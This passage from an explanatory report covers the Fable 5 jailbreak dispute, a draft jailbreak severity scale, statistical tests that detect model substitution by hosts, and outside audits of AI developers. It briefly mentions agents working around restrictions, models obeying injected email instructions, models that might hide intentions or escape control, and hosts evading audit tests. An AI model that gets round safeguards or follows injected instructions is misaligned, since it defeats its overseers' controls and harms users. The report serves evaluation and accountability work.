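According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who helped establish bug bounties, had predicted something similar, saying that any attempted fix "would only weaken the model for defense" (Kahn, *‘Fix this code’*, 2026).

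### What each side claimed, and who checked

Anthropic mainly argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. It tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

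Anthropic did not mention the exploit code in its statement of 12 June, which described the findings as a few minor and previously known vulnerabilities. It later called the exposed behaviour "routine defensive cybersecurity work". That description fits finding and repairing bugs, but it fits writing exploit code less well. Anthropic itself lists exploit development as "high-risk dual use", a category it intends Fable's classifiers to block. The safeguard may therefore have partly failed, even if attackers gained no advantage from it.

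The government never published its evidence, so its reasons are known mostly from what officials told reporters. An administration official told Axios that no other model on the market had reached the level of Mythos, the model underneath Fable. On this view, the weaknesses Amazon found mattered less than what else the same jailbreak might produce. Anthropic compared the outputs in Amazon's report with those of other models, so the two sides were partly answering different questions.

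They also disagreed about Anthropic's conduct. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness". Nolan also cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with it.

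Amazon's report received little independent checking. Moussouris read it because Anthropic asked her to, and according to Techzine's *Fix this code*, she claimed to be the only outside expert who had. She concluded that no real jailbreak had taken place. About 100 security professionals then signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that other models could do similar work, but if Moussouris was the only outside reader, the other signatories had not seen the report.

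The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US Department of Commerce, examined the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. But CAISI is part of the department that issued the directive, and testing the safeguards does not show whether weaker models can match what Amazon obtained. No independent party is known to have repeated Anthropic's comparison or tested the government's claim of a threat. Anthropic named the models it used, but did not say how many attempts each model needed or how much help Anthropic gave it.

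Even the claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak depends on how "universal" is defined. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites a result in Fable 5's system card. The UK AI Security Institute had built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic evidently did not count this as universal. CNAS wrote on 26 June, two weeks after the suspension, that the severity of the Amazon jailbreak was still contested.

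### What the suspension cost customers

Customers had no time to prepare. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, which limited how much anyone could have built on it, but Al Carns, a British MP, said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK were already using it. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so customers could switch to an older Claude model if their software allowed it and the older model was good enough.

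Access returned only partly on 1 July. Subscribers on most paid plans could spend up to half their weekly allowance on Fable until 7 July, and after that had to use separate credits. Customers who used the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had no fixed date for its return. Most organisations outside the United States that had been using Mythos 5 were still waiting for access while Anthropic negotiated with the government.

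Programmers who returned to Fable also got more false alarms from the new classifier. Customers had accepted another drawback at launch, when Anthropic began keeping their Fable data for 30 days to study and stop jailbreaks. This applied even to companies that had strict rules on confidential data and never misused the model.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Such arguments will recur because vendors do not expect to eliminate jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites a proof, published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. If every model has jailbreaks, the existence of one cannot by itself justify withdrawing a model, so vendors and governments need to know how serious each jailbreak is.

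On 30 June Anthropic outlined a scale for grading jailbreaks that it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and it published a fuller draft in early July. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, and its five levels are called, in rising order, Informational, Low, Medium, High and Critical. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A grader first scores the jailbreak on four axes.

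| Axis | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers can already get the same from existing tools, including weaker models | The output is as good as an expert's, or greatly speeds up experts' work, and misuse would have severe consequences |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets, tasks or types of attack |
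| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted finder has kept it secret | It is already public, or very easy to find |

Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, and ease of weaponization concerns skill in using language models. A jailbreak that gives expert hackers a great deal of help but takes weeks of clever prompting to set up would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

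The grader adds the four scores, and the total determines the level. But if the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. The grader may use judgement to raise the level but never to lower it. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include that the vendor cannot fix the jailbreak soon, that the jailbreak becomes worse in combination with other known jailbreaks, and that it has revealed an especially dangerous vulnerability.

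Anthropic also published examples, and Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes one from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection, a database attack that many tutorials explain, is rated CJS-0.

### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

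Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers, became public in December 2021. As an example, Anthropic imagines that a jailbroken model had found the flaw at that time, when no other tool or model could.

The attacker would have gained something unavailable anywhere else, so the first score would be well above zero and the other three would count. If the technique worked only for Log4Shell, its breadth score would be 0, which would lower the total. But the grader could then raise the level, because Log4Shell was a severe, hard-to-find vulnerability in software that many organisations used, and Anthropic lists this as one of the reasons for raising it.

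Suppose somebody jailbreaks a model today and the model finds Log4Shell in an old program. Every scanner already detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak rates CJS-0, no matter how easy the technique is or how many people know it. The model has done the same thing in both years, and only the tools available elsewhere have changed.

The same reasoning would settle the Amazon case in Anthropic's favour if one accepts Anthropic's comparison with other models. If the gain was zero, the jailbreak was CJS-0. But a grader who scored the gain even one point higher would also have to count ease of weaponization and discoverability, and both would probably score high because the technique was simple. A small disagreement about the gain could therefore change the rating considerably.

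The facts behind the other scores were also uncertain. Moussouris described researchers turning the model's output into test scripts by hand, in several stages, but Anthropic said that in one case the model itself had written code demonstrating the exploit. A grader would need to know which was typical before scoring how much work the jailbreak left to the attacker.

### Who sets the baseline?

Capability gain depends on what counts as an existing tool. Anthropic mentions scanners, public hacking software and "comparable publicly deployed resources", which leaves whoever is grading to choose the comparison. In the Amazon case, Anthropic chose the comparison models, and most of them were its own.

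Rating a jailbreak's severity against what attackers can already get elsewhere makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, since a vendor gains little by blocking something available elsewhere. But because that baseline moves, the ratings are a poor guide to whether models in general are becoming more dangerous. If one vendor releases a model that readily finds serious vulnerabilities, the severity rating of a jailbreak that gets another vendor's model to find the same ones may fall to zero. Every vendor could then rate its own jailbreaks as harmless even though attackers had better tools than before.

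0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* shows how much the choice matters. 0DIN, a bug bounty platform for AI flaws, scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10. Up to four points depend on how many vendors and models a technique affects, and the other six on how easily it adapts to other subjects and how dangerous the answers are. A technique that works on every leading model therefore scores higher with 0DIN, but it might score lower on the CJS scale because each vendor could point out that attackers can get the same answers from its competitors.

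0DIN measures how widespread a problem is and CJS measures the advantage one model gives, so neither approach is wrong. But a customer told that a jailbreak is "informational" should ask which tools the grader compared it with, and when. Vendors could answer in a line or two by listing the models, the number of attempts and the success rates.

### When the vendor is also the grader

The rule against lowering a level offers limited protection against a vendor that wants to play down bad news, because the same vendor chooses the four scores. If it can give a 0 for capability gain, it does not need to overrule the total to get a low result.

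Resilient Cyber, a newsletter for security practitioners, argues that a scale owned by the companies whose models it grades will lack credibility. It favours an established industry body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance and is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter's writer discloses being a founding member of that project. The argument is still sound, but Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also have people among the founding members, so moving the scale to OWASP would reduce the vendors' influence without removing it.

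Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a check that would work even if vendors keep grading the severity of reported jailbreaks. A finder could appeal a grade to an independent expert. A vendor would need its leadership's approval to overrule the expert and would have to publish how often it did so, so the public could see if it habitually graded too low.

CNAS wants the government to take the lead. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak, test it on models from across the industry and grade it. CNAS suggests slightly different axes, including "depth", which records whether a jailbreak works for one exchange, throughout a long conversation or while an agent carries out extended tasks. The draft CJS scale has no separate axis for depth, though it matters a good deal to customers who run agents.

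Government graders could repeat a vendor's comparison with other models, which is the check that was missing in June. But the government was not neutral in June either, because it was already fighting Anthropic in court over the company's limits on military use. According to Kahn, an unnamed source told Axios that Anthropic's choice of Moussouris might have made relations worse, because the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat". A grader both sides had accepted before the dispute would have been harder to dismiss.

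No grader can remove every disagreement. Software security has had a shared scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), for about two decades, yet Microsoft and the US vulnerability database gave EchoLeak different scores. A CVSS score is also a poor measure of a particular customer's risk. Resilient Cyber cites research that found fixing vulnerabilities in order of CVSS severity alone worked no better than picking them at random, and notes that the US government no longer uses those scores to set its agencies' repair deadlines.

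CJS has the same limitation. A jailbreak gets the same CJS level in a chatbot that answers questions about deliveries as in an agent that can change a company's live systems, although the consequences are very different. A customer running such an agent may need to act on a jailbreak that the vendor rates as Low.

A jailbreak also scores higher on the discoverability axis if its finder posts it online than if they report it in confidence. This correctly reflects the immediate danger, but if the vendor uses the level to decide how quickly to act, discreet finders may wait longer for a fix, which gives them an incentive to publish.

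### Why the scale does not carry over to biology

Anthropic designed CJS for cyberattacks, and several of its assumptions fail for biological weapons. The first is that a discovery helps defenders as well as attackers. This is true of software vulnerabilities, because the software's maker can repair them, and Anthropic relies on it when it lets Fable find vulnerabilities that other models can find too. Detailed instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous help defenders much less, and no fix can be distributed to the world's population the way a software patch can be sent to users.

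The zero-gain rule is therefore riskier in biology. A method for making a weapon is no safer because a second model also explains it. If two vendors' models both gave dangerous answers, each vendor could cite the other's model and rate the jailbreak of its own as informational.

Breadth also matters differently in hacking and biology. A hacking technique that works on many targets lets criminals repeat an attack, so scoring a narrow one lower makes sense. In biology, a jailbreak that gets just one question answered could supply the step an attacker was missing, and one successful attack could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

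Finally, graders cannot measure the gain in the same way. Anthropic could give the same code to several models and see which found the vulnerabilities. Nobody can safely test a weapon recipe by following it, so graders must rely on expert opinion and indirect trials. The experts who rated Claude's help with biology and chemistry disagreed widely. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want shared severity standards for biology too, and suggest building on BioTIER, an existing standard. Building on BioTIER seems more promising than adapting CJS.

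### What has happened since July

Anthropic opened its unpaid HackerOne programme along with the scale. Anyone can use the programme to report jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks, and they do not have to sign an NDA. Getting the model to reveal its system prompt does not count, since Anthropic publishes those prompts.

The programme filled a gap. In June, the rules of Anthropic's main bug bounty still excluded jailbreaks and gave an email address for reporting them. Anthropic's separate bounty for universal jailbreaks is open only to approved applicants, who get free access to a copy of its latest model with the current classifiers.

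Anthropic also promised to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock and to begin countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak at the highest severity level. Its example of this level is a jailbreak that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks. It set no deadlines for the lower levels, where most reports are likely to fall.

The idea of a common scale has gained support. On 10 November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, the vendors' industry body, had proposed a CVSS-style rating system. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of the CJS axes. The resemblance suggests that the Forum built on Anthropic's draft, but does not show that the Forum's system has replaced CJS.

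In late November Anthropic was still describing CJS as an early draft, but it may be using CJS terms anyway. In the September system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak. If that refers to CJS-4, the statement does not rule out jailbreaks rated High, which by Anthropic's definition can be several times more serious than Medium ones.

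## How can a customer check what a system card claims?

A result in a system card is useful to a customer only if the vendor is serving the model it tested and the customer's use resembles the test. Customers can check much of this themselves, but not claims about weapons or covert sabotage, for which they depend on outsiders with better access.

### Which version is behind the name?

Software that uses a hosted model sends a model name with each request. Some names always refer to the same version and often end in its date. Others are aliases, which the vendor can switch to a newer version. On 2 October 2024, OpenAI moved the alias gpt-4o from the version dated 13 May to the one dated 6 August, so customers who used the alias got a different model that day without changing their software.

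Anyone who relies on a system card should use a fixed model name where the vendor offers one. *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* gives the API name as claude-fable-5, which has no date, but a customer can't tell from that alone whether Anthropic might put a revised model behind it. Even under a fixed name, the vendor may keep only the weights unchanged. Fable 5 kept its name when it returned in July with a new classifier, so a customer who had measured in June how often it blocked harmless requests had to measure again.

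Vendors also retire old versions. They announce a shutdown date, usually with a suggested replacement, and requests to the old name fail after that date. The replacement will have its own card or update. The best time to read it and rerun one's own tests is before the shutdown, while both versions can still be compared.

Many customers buy a model through a cloud company. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offered Fable 5 from its first day. A reseller may use different names and retirement dates, add its own filters, or lack some of the vendor's features. On its own API, Anthropic was testing an option that automatically passed blocked requests to another Claude model. Customers on other platforms had to build this into their own software. A company that moved from Anthropic's API to another platform without noticing this difference would start getting refusals where it used to get answers,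 even though the model was the same.

### When one name covers two models

At launch, Anthropic's apps passed requests on certain subjects from Fable 5 to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's announcement listed cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and suspected distillation, which means copying a model's abilities on a large scale by training another model on its answers. In the company's early data, fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) quotes Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, as saying the company was being "deliberately more conservative", so some legitimate work would also go to the older model.

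The 5% is an average over all users, so a biology laboratory might have got most of its answers from Opus 4.8 and a law firm none. The laboratory would have needed the Fable 5 card to understand the classifiers and the Opus 4.8 card to judge the answers. Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5 covered only the sessions without a switch.

Fable 5's API returned refusals with the status code that normally means success, so a program that checked only for error codes would have counted a refusal as an answer. The developer's setup determined whether the end user saw a refusal or a reply from another model, so two products "powered by Fable 5" could behave differently.

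The same ambiguity affected test scores. According to *Behold Mythos!*, the testing company Artificial Analysis put Fable 5 at the top of its Intelligence Index, four points ahead of Opus 4.8, but it ran Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. The score therefore reflects the two models combined. It is a fair guide for people using Anthropic's apps, but a developer who set up no fallback would have got refusals on any questions that Opus 4.8 answered as the fallback.

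Customers can track announced model switches by storing, with each answer, the model name the API returned and the reason the answer ended. These records will not reveal a switch that the vendor conceals, so to detect one, customers have to look for statistical traces in the answers themselves.

### Model Equality Testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test of companies that host other developers' downloadable models. Such a host can save money by quantising the model (storing its weights less precisely) and may not tell its customers.

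The auditor sends the same prompts to the host and to a trusted copy of the model, and collects several answers to each. The similarity of two answers is the share of positions at which they have the same token or character. The auditor then computes

D = S(trusted, trusted) + S(host, host) − 2 × S(trusted, host)

where S is the average similarity between two answers to the same prompt. If both sides run the same model in the same way, the three averages are about equal and D is close to zero. Suppose that two trusted answers agree at 30% of positions, and so do two of the host's, but a trusted answer and a host's answer agree at only 25%. Then D = 0.30 + 0.30 − 0.50 = 0.10.

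To check whether chance could explain that figure, the auditor pools all the answers, splits them at random into two new groups and recomputes D, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If the real D is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the auditor concludes that the models differ, accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm.

A test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, this test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as quantisation and watermarking (hiding a statistical signature in the text). Swaps to an entirely different model were easier to detect, and the test caught all of them except between members of the Llama family, where its power could fall to about 75%.

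Gao and colleagues then used the test on 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. It flagged 11 services, and each audit cost less than $1. All four of Perplexity's services failed. Perplexity's answers were less varied than those from Meta's weights. When asked to continue a passage about a book, its version gave the same publisher and year in all three samples. All of Together.ai's services passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together.ai. The researchers did not share the results with any host before publication.

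Those services may have changed since 2024. A failed test also showed only that the output differed from that of Meta's weights, not why. The host might have quantised the model, set the randomness of its answers incorrectly, or substituted a cheaper model.

### How substitution tests fail

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, examined what happens when a host tries to avoid detection. Asking the model for its name was nearly useless, because models can seldom report their own size or precision correctly and a hidden system prompt can make them give a false name. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's style did no better than chance at telling quantised models from the originals. Benchmarks did little better, with Llama 3 70B scoring 78.2 on a general knowledge test and its quantised version scoring 77.8.

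Model Equality Testing failed when a host used a quantised model for 20% of requests and the real model for the rest. It detected the substitution only about 5% of the time, the same as its false alarm rate. A host could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the real model. Customers can make this harder by testing with prompts from their own work, which nobody else has seen.

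An honest host's answers can also differ from those of a reference copy of the model. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services with randomness turned off, and none of the answers exactly matched those from their own copy, probably because of differences in hardware and software. An auditor who treated every mismatch as cheating would have accused all of these services.

In October 2026, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, addressed both problems. They run each answer through a trusted copy of the model, which gives the probability of every token, and compute how improbable the whole answer is:

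z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprisal of token t (the negative logarithm of its probability), and Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of the surprisal that the trusted model would produce at that point. An answer from the right model should have a z near zero. Legitimate settings, such as a higher temperature, shift the z values of all the answers together, so the researchers first find the temperature that best centres the batch. They then count the answers with z still above 3. In their tests, they flagged a host if the count out of 200 answers exceeded a threshold, which ranged from five to eight depending on the model and answer length.

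The method falsely flagged each of 26 honest services at most 6.9% of the time. When a different model wrote 10% of the answers, the method detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and the median detection rate was 99%. Each audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took a few minutes on a graphics processor. On the short-answer tests, neither Model Equality Testing nor a rank-based test had any power to detect the same 10% mixture. *DiFR* (2025) explains that the rank-based test compares one answer from the host with about 100 from a local copy.

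API-TAIL did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, which customers have particular reason to worry about. In one setting with long answers, its power to detect the swap never exceeded 7%, even when the old release wrote a quarter of the answers and no matter how many requests the auditor sent. The method also flagged a service that openly added its own system prompt, in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. That service had not swapped the model, although it had changed what customers received.

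### What these tests can do for closed models

All these methods compare a service with a trusted copy of the model, which customers don't have for Claude or GPT. Cai and colleagues got their strongest software evidence from log probabilities, which some APIs return to show how likely each token was, but checking these also requires a copy of the model. In March 2025, OpenAI returned log probabilities for up to 20 candidate tokens, and Anthropic returned none.

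A customer can still compare a model's current answers with its earlier ones, as Gao and colleagues suggest. It could collect ten answers to each of 25 prompts on the day it adopts the model, repeat this every month, and compute D between each new set and the first. A customer who buys through a reseller can also compare the reseller's answers with the vendor's. This costs little and catches large changes, but it can't show that the model was the one in the system card to begin with. A positive result could come from a new safeguard or system prompt as easily as from new weights, so the customer would then need to ask the vendor what changed.

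Trusted hardware would be a much better way to check. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area and sign a statement of exactly which program and weights they loaded. Cai and colleagues measured a loss of less than 3% in total output on one such processor handling 64 requests at once. A vendor's system card could include a digital fingerprint of the weights without revealing them, and customers could check that the signed statement matched. They would then have to trust the processor's maker as well as the vendor's claim that it had tested those weights. However, customers can only do this if the vendor offers it.

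### Notice of model changes in the contract

Since a customer can detect a change without being able to explain it, the contract should require the vendor to explain. A business with enough bargaining power could ask for terms that cover:

- the exact version it is buying, and whether the vendor can move the name to another
- advance notice of new weights, and of any new rule that sends requests to a different model
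- the shortest time between a retirement notice and the shutdown, with both versions running meanwhile
- which system card and updates apply to the version
- who must give notice when the customer buys through a reseller

A vendor cannot reasonably promise advance notice of every change to its safeguards. It has to block a dangerous published jailbreak the same day, and advance notice might help attackers. But it could promise to tell customers within a few days of tightening a safeguard, and to say which kinds of request are likely to get worse results.

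No contractual notice period would have kept Fable 5 running in June, when the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw it. A substitute agreed and tested in advance would have helped customers, as would a right to leave without penalty if the outage continued. Small customers usually have to accept the vendor's standard terms, so they should watch its change log and rerun their own tests.

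### How many prompts a customer needs

Even if the card covers the version the customer uses, the vendor's results may not carry over to the customer's work. Many of OpenAI's tests for GPT-6 Astra use unusually difficult conversations, so a customer with easy questions should see fewer failures than the card reports, and one with unusual questions may see more. To find out, the customer has to run its own prompts, and it needs more of them to rule out rarer failures.

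Suppose a company tries 600 prompts and finds no failures. The true failure rate, p, may still be above zero. The chance of no failures in 600 independent trials is (1 − p)⁶⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.005. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.5%. A shortcut is to divide three by the number of trials, which here gives 3/600, or 0.5%.

The same shortcut shows which of a vendor's claims are impractical for a customer to check. In OpenAI's test of prompt injection, attacks succeeded against Astra 0.21% of the time. A customer would need about 1,430 trials without a failure to show that its own rate was no higher. If its rate were 0.21%, it would expect about three failures in that many trials, so it would probably not get a clean result. Anthropic reports that agents worked around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions, which would take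 about 30,000 clean completions to confirm. Few customers can run that many tests, though one with busy agents might find enough completions in its logs.

Testing a specific claim takes more trials than many people expect. Suppose a vendor claims a failure rate of 1% and the customer wants to find out if the real rate is 2%. It accepts a 5% risk of wrongly rejecting the claim (a one-sided test) and wants an 80% chance of detecting the higher rate. The usual approximation gives

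n = [1.645 × √(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.842 × √(0.02 × 0.98)]² / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 792

or about 800 prompts. The customer would expect eight failures if the claim is true and 16 if the rate is 2%. If it rejects the claim at 13 or more failures, it will catch a 2% rate about 80% of the time, and will wrongly reject a true claim about 6% of the time. The error is slightly over 5% because failures come in whole numbers. With only 100 prompts, the customer would expect one failure or two, which tells it almost nothing.

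These calculations assume that the prompts are independent and representative of real use. Rewording 60 questions ten times each produces 600 prompts, but a model that gets one wording right will often get the others right too. If the correlation between versions of a question is 0.5, the 600 prompts carry as much information as about 109 independent ones (600 / (1 + 9 × 0.5)). The upper limit on the failure rate then rises from 0.5% to nearly 3%.

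A random sample of last month's requests, with personal details removed, is usually more representative than questions that staff invent. It is still a poor guide to attacks, because attackers search for the very rare prompts that work. The customer's reviewers also have to recognise failures. If they miss half of the wrong answers, 600 apparently clean trials support an upper limit of about 1% on the failure rate. The customer has to start the count again when the vendor changes the model.

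### What outside evaluators have seen

Customers are unlikely to test whether a model can help build a weapon. Outside evaluators do some of this work, mostly when a vendor invites them, although the EU's Code of Practice requires independent assessment in certain cases. The Frontier Model Forum, the vendors' industry body, says such assessments can help confirm claims "in appropriate contexts". If a system card names an evaluator, customers should find out what the evaluator had access to, who paid for the work, and who controlled the published text.

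Government institutes do not depend on vendors for money, but they often have little time to test a model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The UK institute also had only what Anthropic called a brief initial testing window when it worked on jailbreaking Fable 5 in June 2026, and it is unknown how much more it would have found in a month. The institutes are trying to agree on methods, and NAAIMES (2026), an international network whose ten members include Britain, Japan, the European Union and the United States, has issued a best practice document on third-party evaluators.

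METR has done two very different kinds of work at Anthropic. The first is a short evaluation before a release, which is summarised in the system card. For Mythos 5.1, METR had API access for ten business days, received scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, and interviewed one staff member (METR, 2026). It received no payment. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

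Such summaries support narrower conclusions than a reader might assume. METR (2026) said in its summary for Claude Opus 5.5 that it had not tried to verify whether Anthropic was complying with any threshold in its policies, and had not assessed the model's alignment. For Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. In the Mythos 5.2 card, published on 9 November, METR (2026) reported observations from 23 September about an early version of the model. Customers therefore need to check that outside results apply to the version they use, as they do with the vendor's own results.

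METR's second kind of work was much more thorough. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes their access as "employee-like". METR took no payment but received free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

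The resulting estimate of 1.9 measures how much faster Anthropic's models have been improving on an index of benchmarks since October 2025, whatever the cause. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone accounts for a speed-up of roughly 1.7 times, which is somewhat further than 1.9 from Anthropic's threshold of a doubling. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4.

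Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. According to a summary on a Korean forum for programmers, *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026), the agreement originally included a check on how Anthropic allocates its computing power, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through. The summary adds that METR thinks readers have to rely on its judgement more than is desirable.

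METR has nevertheless disagreed with Anthropic publicly. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An evaluator that publishes such findings is more believable when it agrees with the company.

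Reviewers' right to publish has also changed. When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed another part of the August report, Anthropic could veto the whole review, though it redacted nothing. For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that there were redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR had to leave out far more the second time because it was shown far more. Some of this trade-off is probably unavoidable, and the right to disclose redactions at least lets readers know where the gaps are.

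### What a full audit would add

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose audits that cover a whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. They define four AI Assurance Levels. At AAL-1, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover one system. At AAL-2, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's statements. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible. Only at AAL-4 could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, so nobody can offer customers that assurance today.

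The table compares this proposal with existing work.

| | Access | Independence | Payment | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | The model before release, sometimes for less than a week | Separate from the vendor, but part of a government | Public money | The UK institute publishes some findings itself; vendors summarise others in their cards |
| METR's summaries in Anthropic's cards | API for ten business days (Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5), plus information from Anthropic | Non-profit; Anthropic could edit the draft | None | Published in the card; METR approves the text |
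| METR's November assessment | Eleven weeks at the company, with interviews and internal data | Non-profit; Anthropic removed one check | None, but free tokens | METR publishes; Anthropic can redact non-public information |
| Audits proposed by Brundage and colleagues | Model internals, training, computing, governance records and staff, depending on the level | Disclosed financial ties and waiting periods between jobs in auditing and industry | Open; they want models that make auditors less dependent on the company | Public summary or redacted report; full version for the board and some regulators |

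Payment is the hardest part of the proposal. Many assessors are small organisations that could easily become dependent on the companies they evaluate, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*. Working without payment avoids the most obvious conflict, but an assessor may still depend on vendors in other ways. METR uses access and tokens from several vendors for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations, and a vendor could withdraw them. Brundage and colleagues want a body to oversee the auditors, like the one that supervises company auditors in the United States. Some contributors to their paper work for organisations that carry out AI evaluations, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and might gain from a larger market for audits, though they also know better than most how current arrangements fall short.

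Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues more fundamentally in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing is premature, because companies do not yet make structured claims about risk that anybody could cleanly verify. There is also no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control, and a model may recognise an outsider's test as easily as the vendor's. This objection is strong against auditing a broad judgement such as "low" risk, but weaker against auditing the many concrete statements in a system card. An auditor with access to Anthropic's records could check how the company counted the 0.01% of completions, or whether it ran every test it was supposed to run, even without better ways to measure risk.

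Cotra would also make more of the evidence public, whereas Brundage and colleagues think some details must stay confidential and experts should examine them on everyone's behalf. The second approach is more realistic for a customer, provided the auditor can publish unfavourable findings. The external auditors promised under the White House Accord, due by 31 December, will be an early test of whether companies agree to that.

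### AEF-1 and ISO/IEC 42001

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent testing organisations, published the AEF-1 standard in 2025. Charnock and colleagues quote it as setting "minimum operating conditions" for an outside evaluation. One condition is that evaluators have enough technical access to assess the characteristics they are testing. For example, an evaluator testing whether a model hides its intentions could object that it needs to see the model's reasoning. Agreed conditions also save both sides from negotiating every evaluation from scratch.

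The standard does not specify exactly which access each kind of test requires. Charnock and colleagues try to fill that gap by defining three levels of access. At the lowest level, evaluators can only send prompts and read answers, and they get minimal information about the model. At the middle level, they get substantial information and some view of the model's internal workings. At the highest level, they get full access, including the ability to train the model further. If a vendor reports that an evaluation met AEF-1, customers learn something about the conditions of the test. They still have to read the findings, because a model can do badly in a properly run evaluation.

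Vendors may also show customers a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. To earn one, a company must show an outside auditor that it has suitable policies, assigns responsibility, assesses risks, reviews its own work and corrects problems. The certificate is useful because a company without these practices is unlikely to handle a flaw report well.

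But the certificate covers the organisation, not a particular model. The standard sets no maximum failure rate, and the auditor does not rerun the tests in a system card, so a certified company could serve a model that obeys hidden instructions in one email out of 50. Certificates normally last three years, with yearly checks, and a vendor may release a dozen models in that time. A certificate may also cover only some of the vendor's products or offices. A buyer should ask for the scope statement, which lists what the certificate covers, and for test results on the exact version it plans to use.

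## How can a customer tell whether a disclosure programme works?

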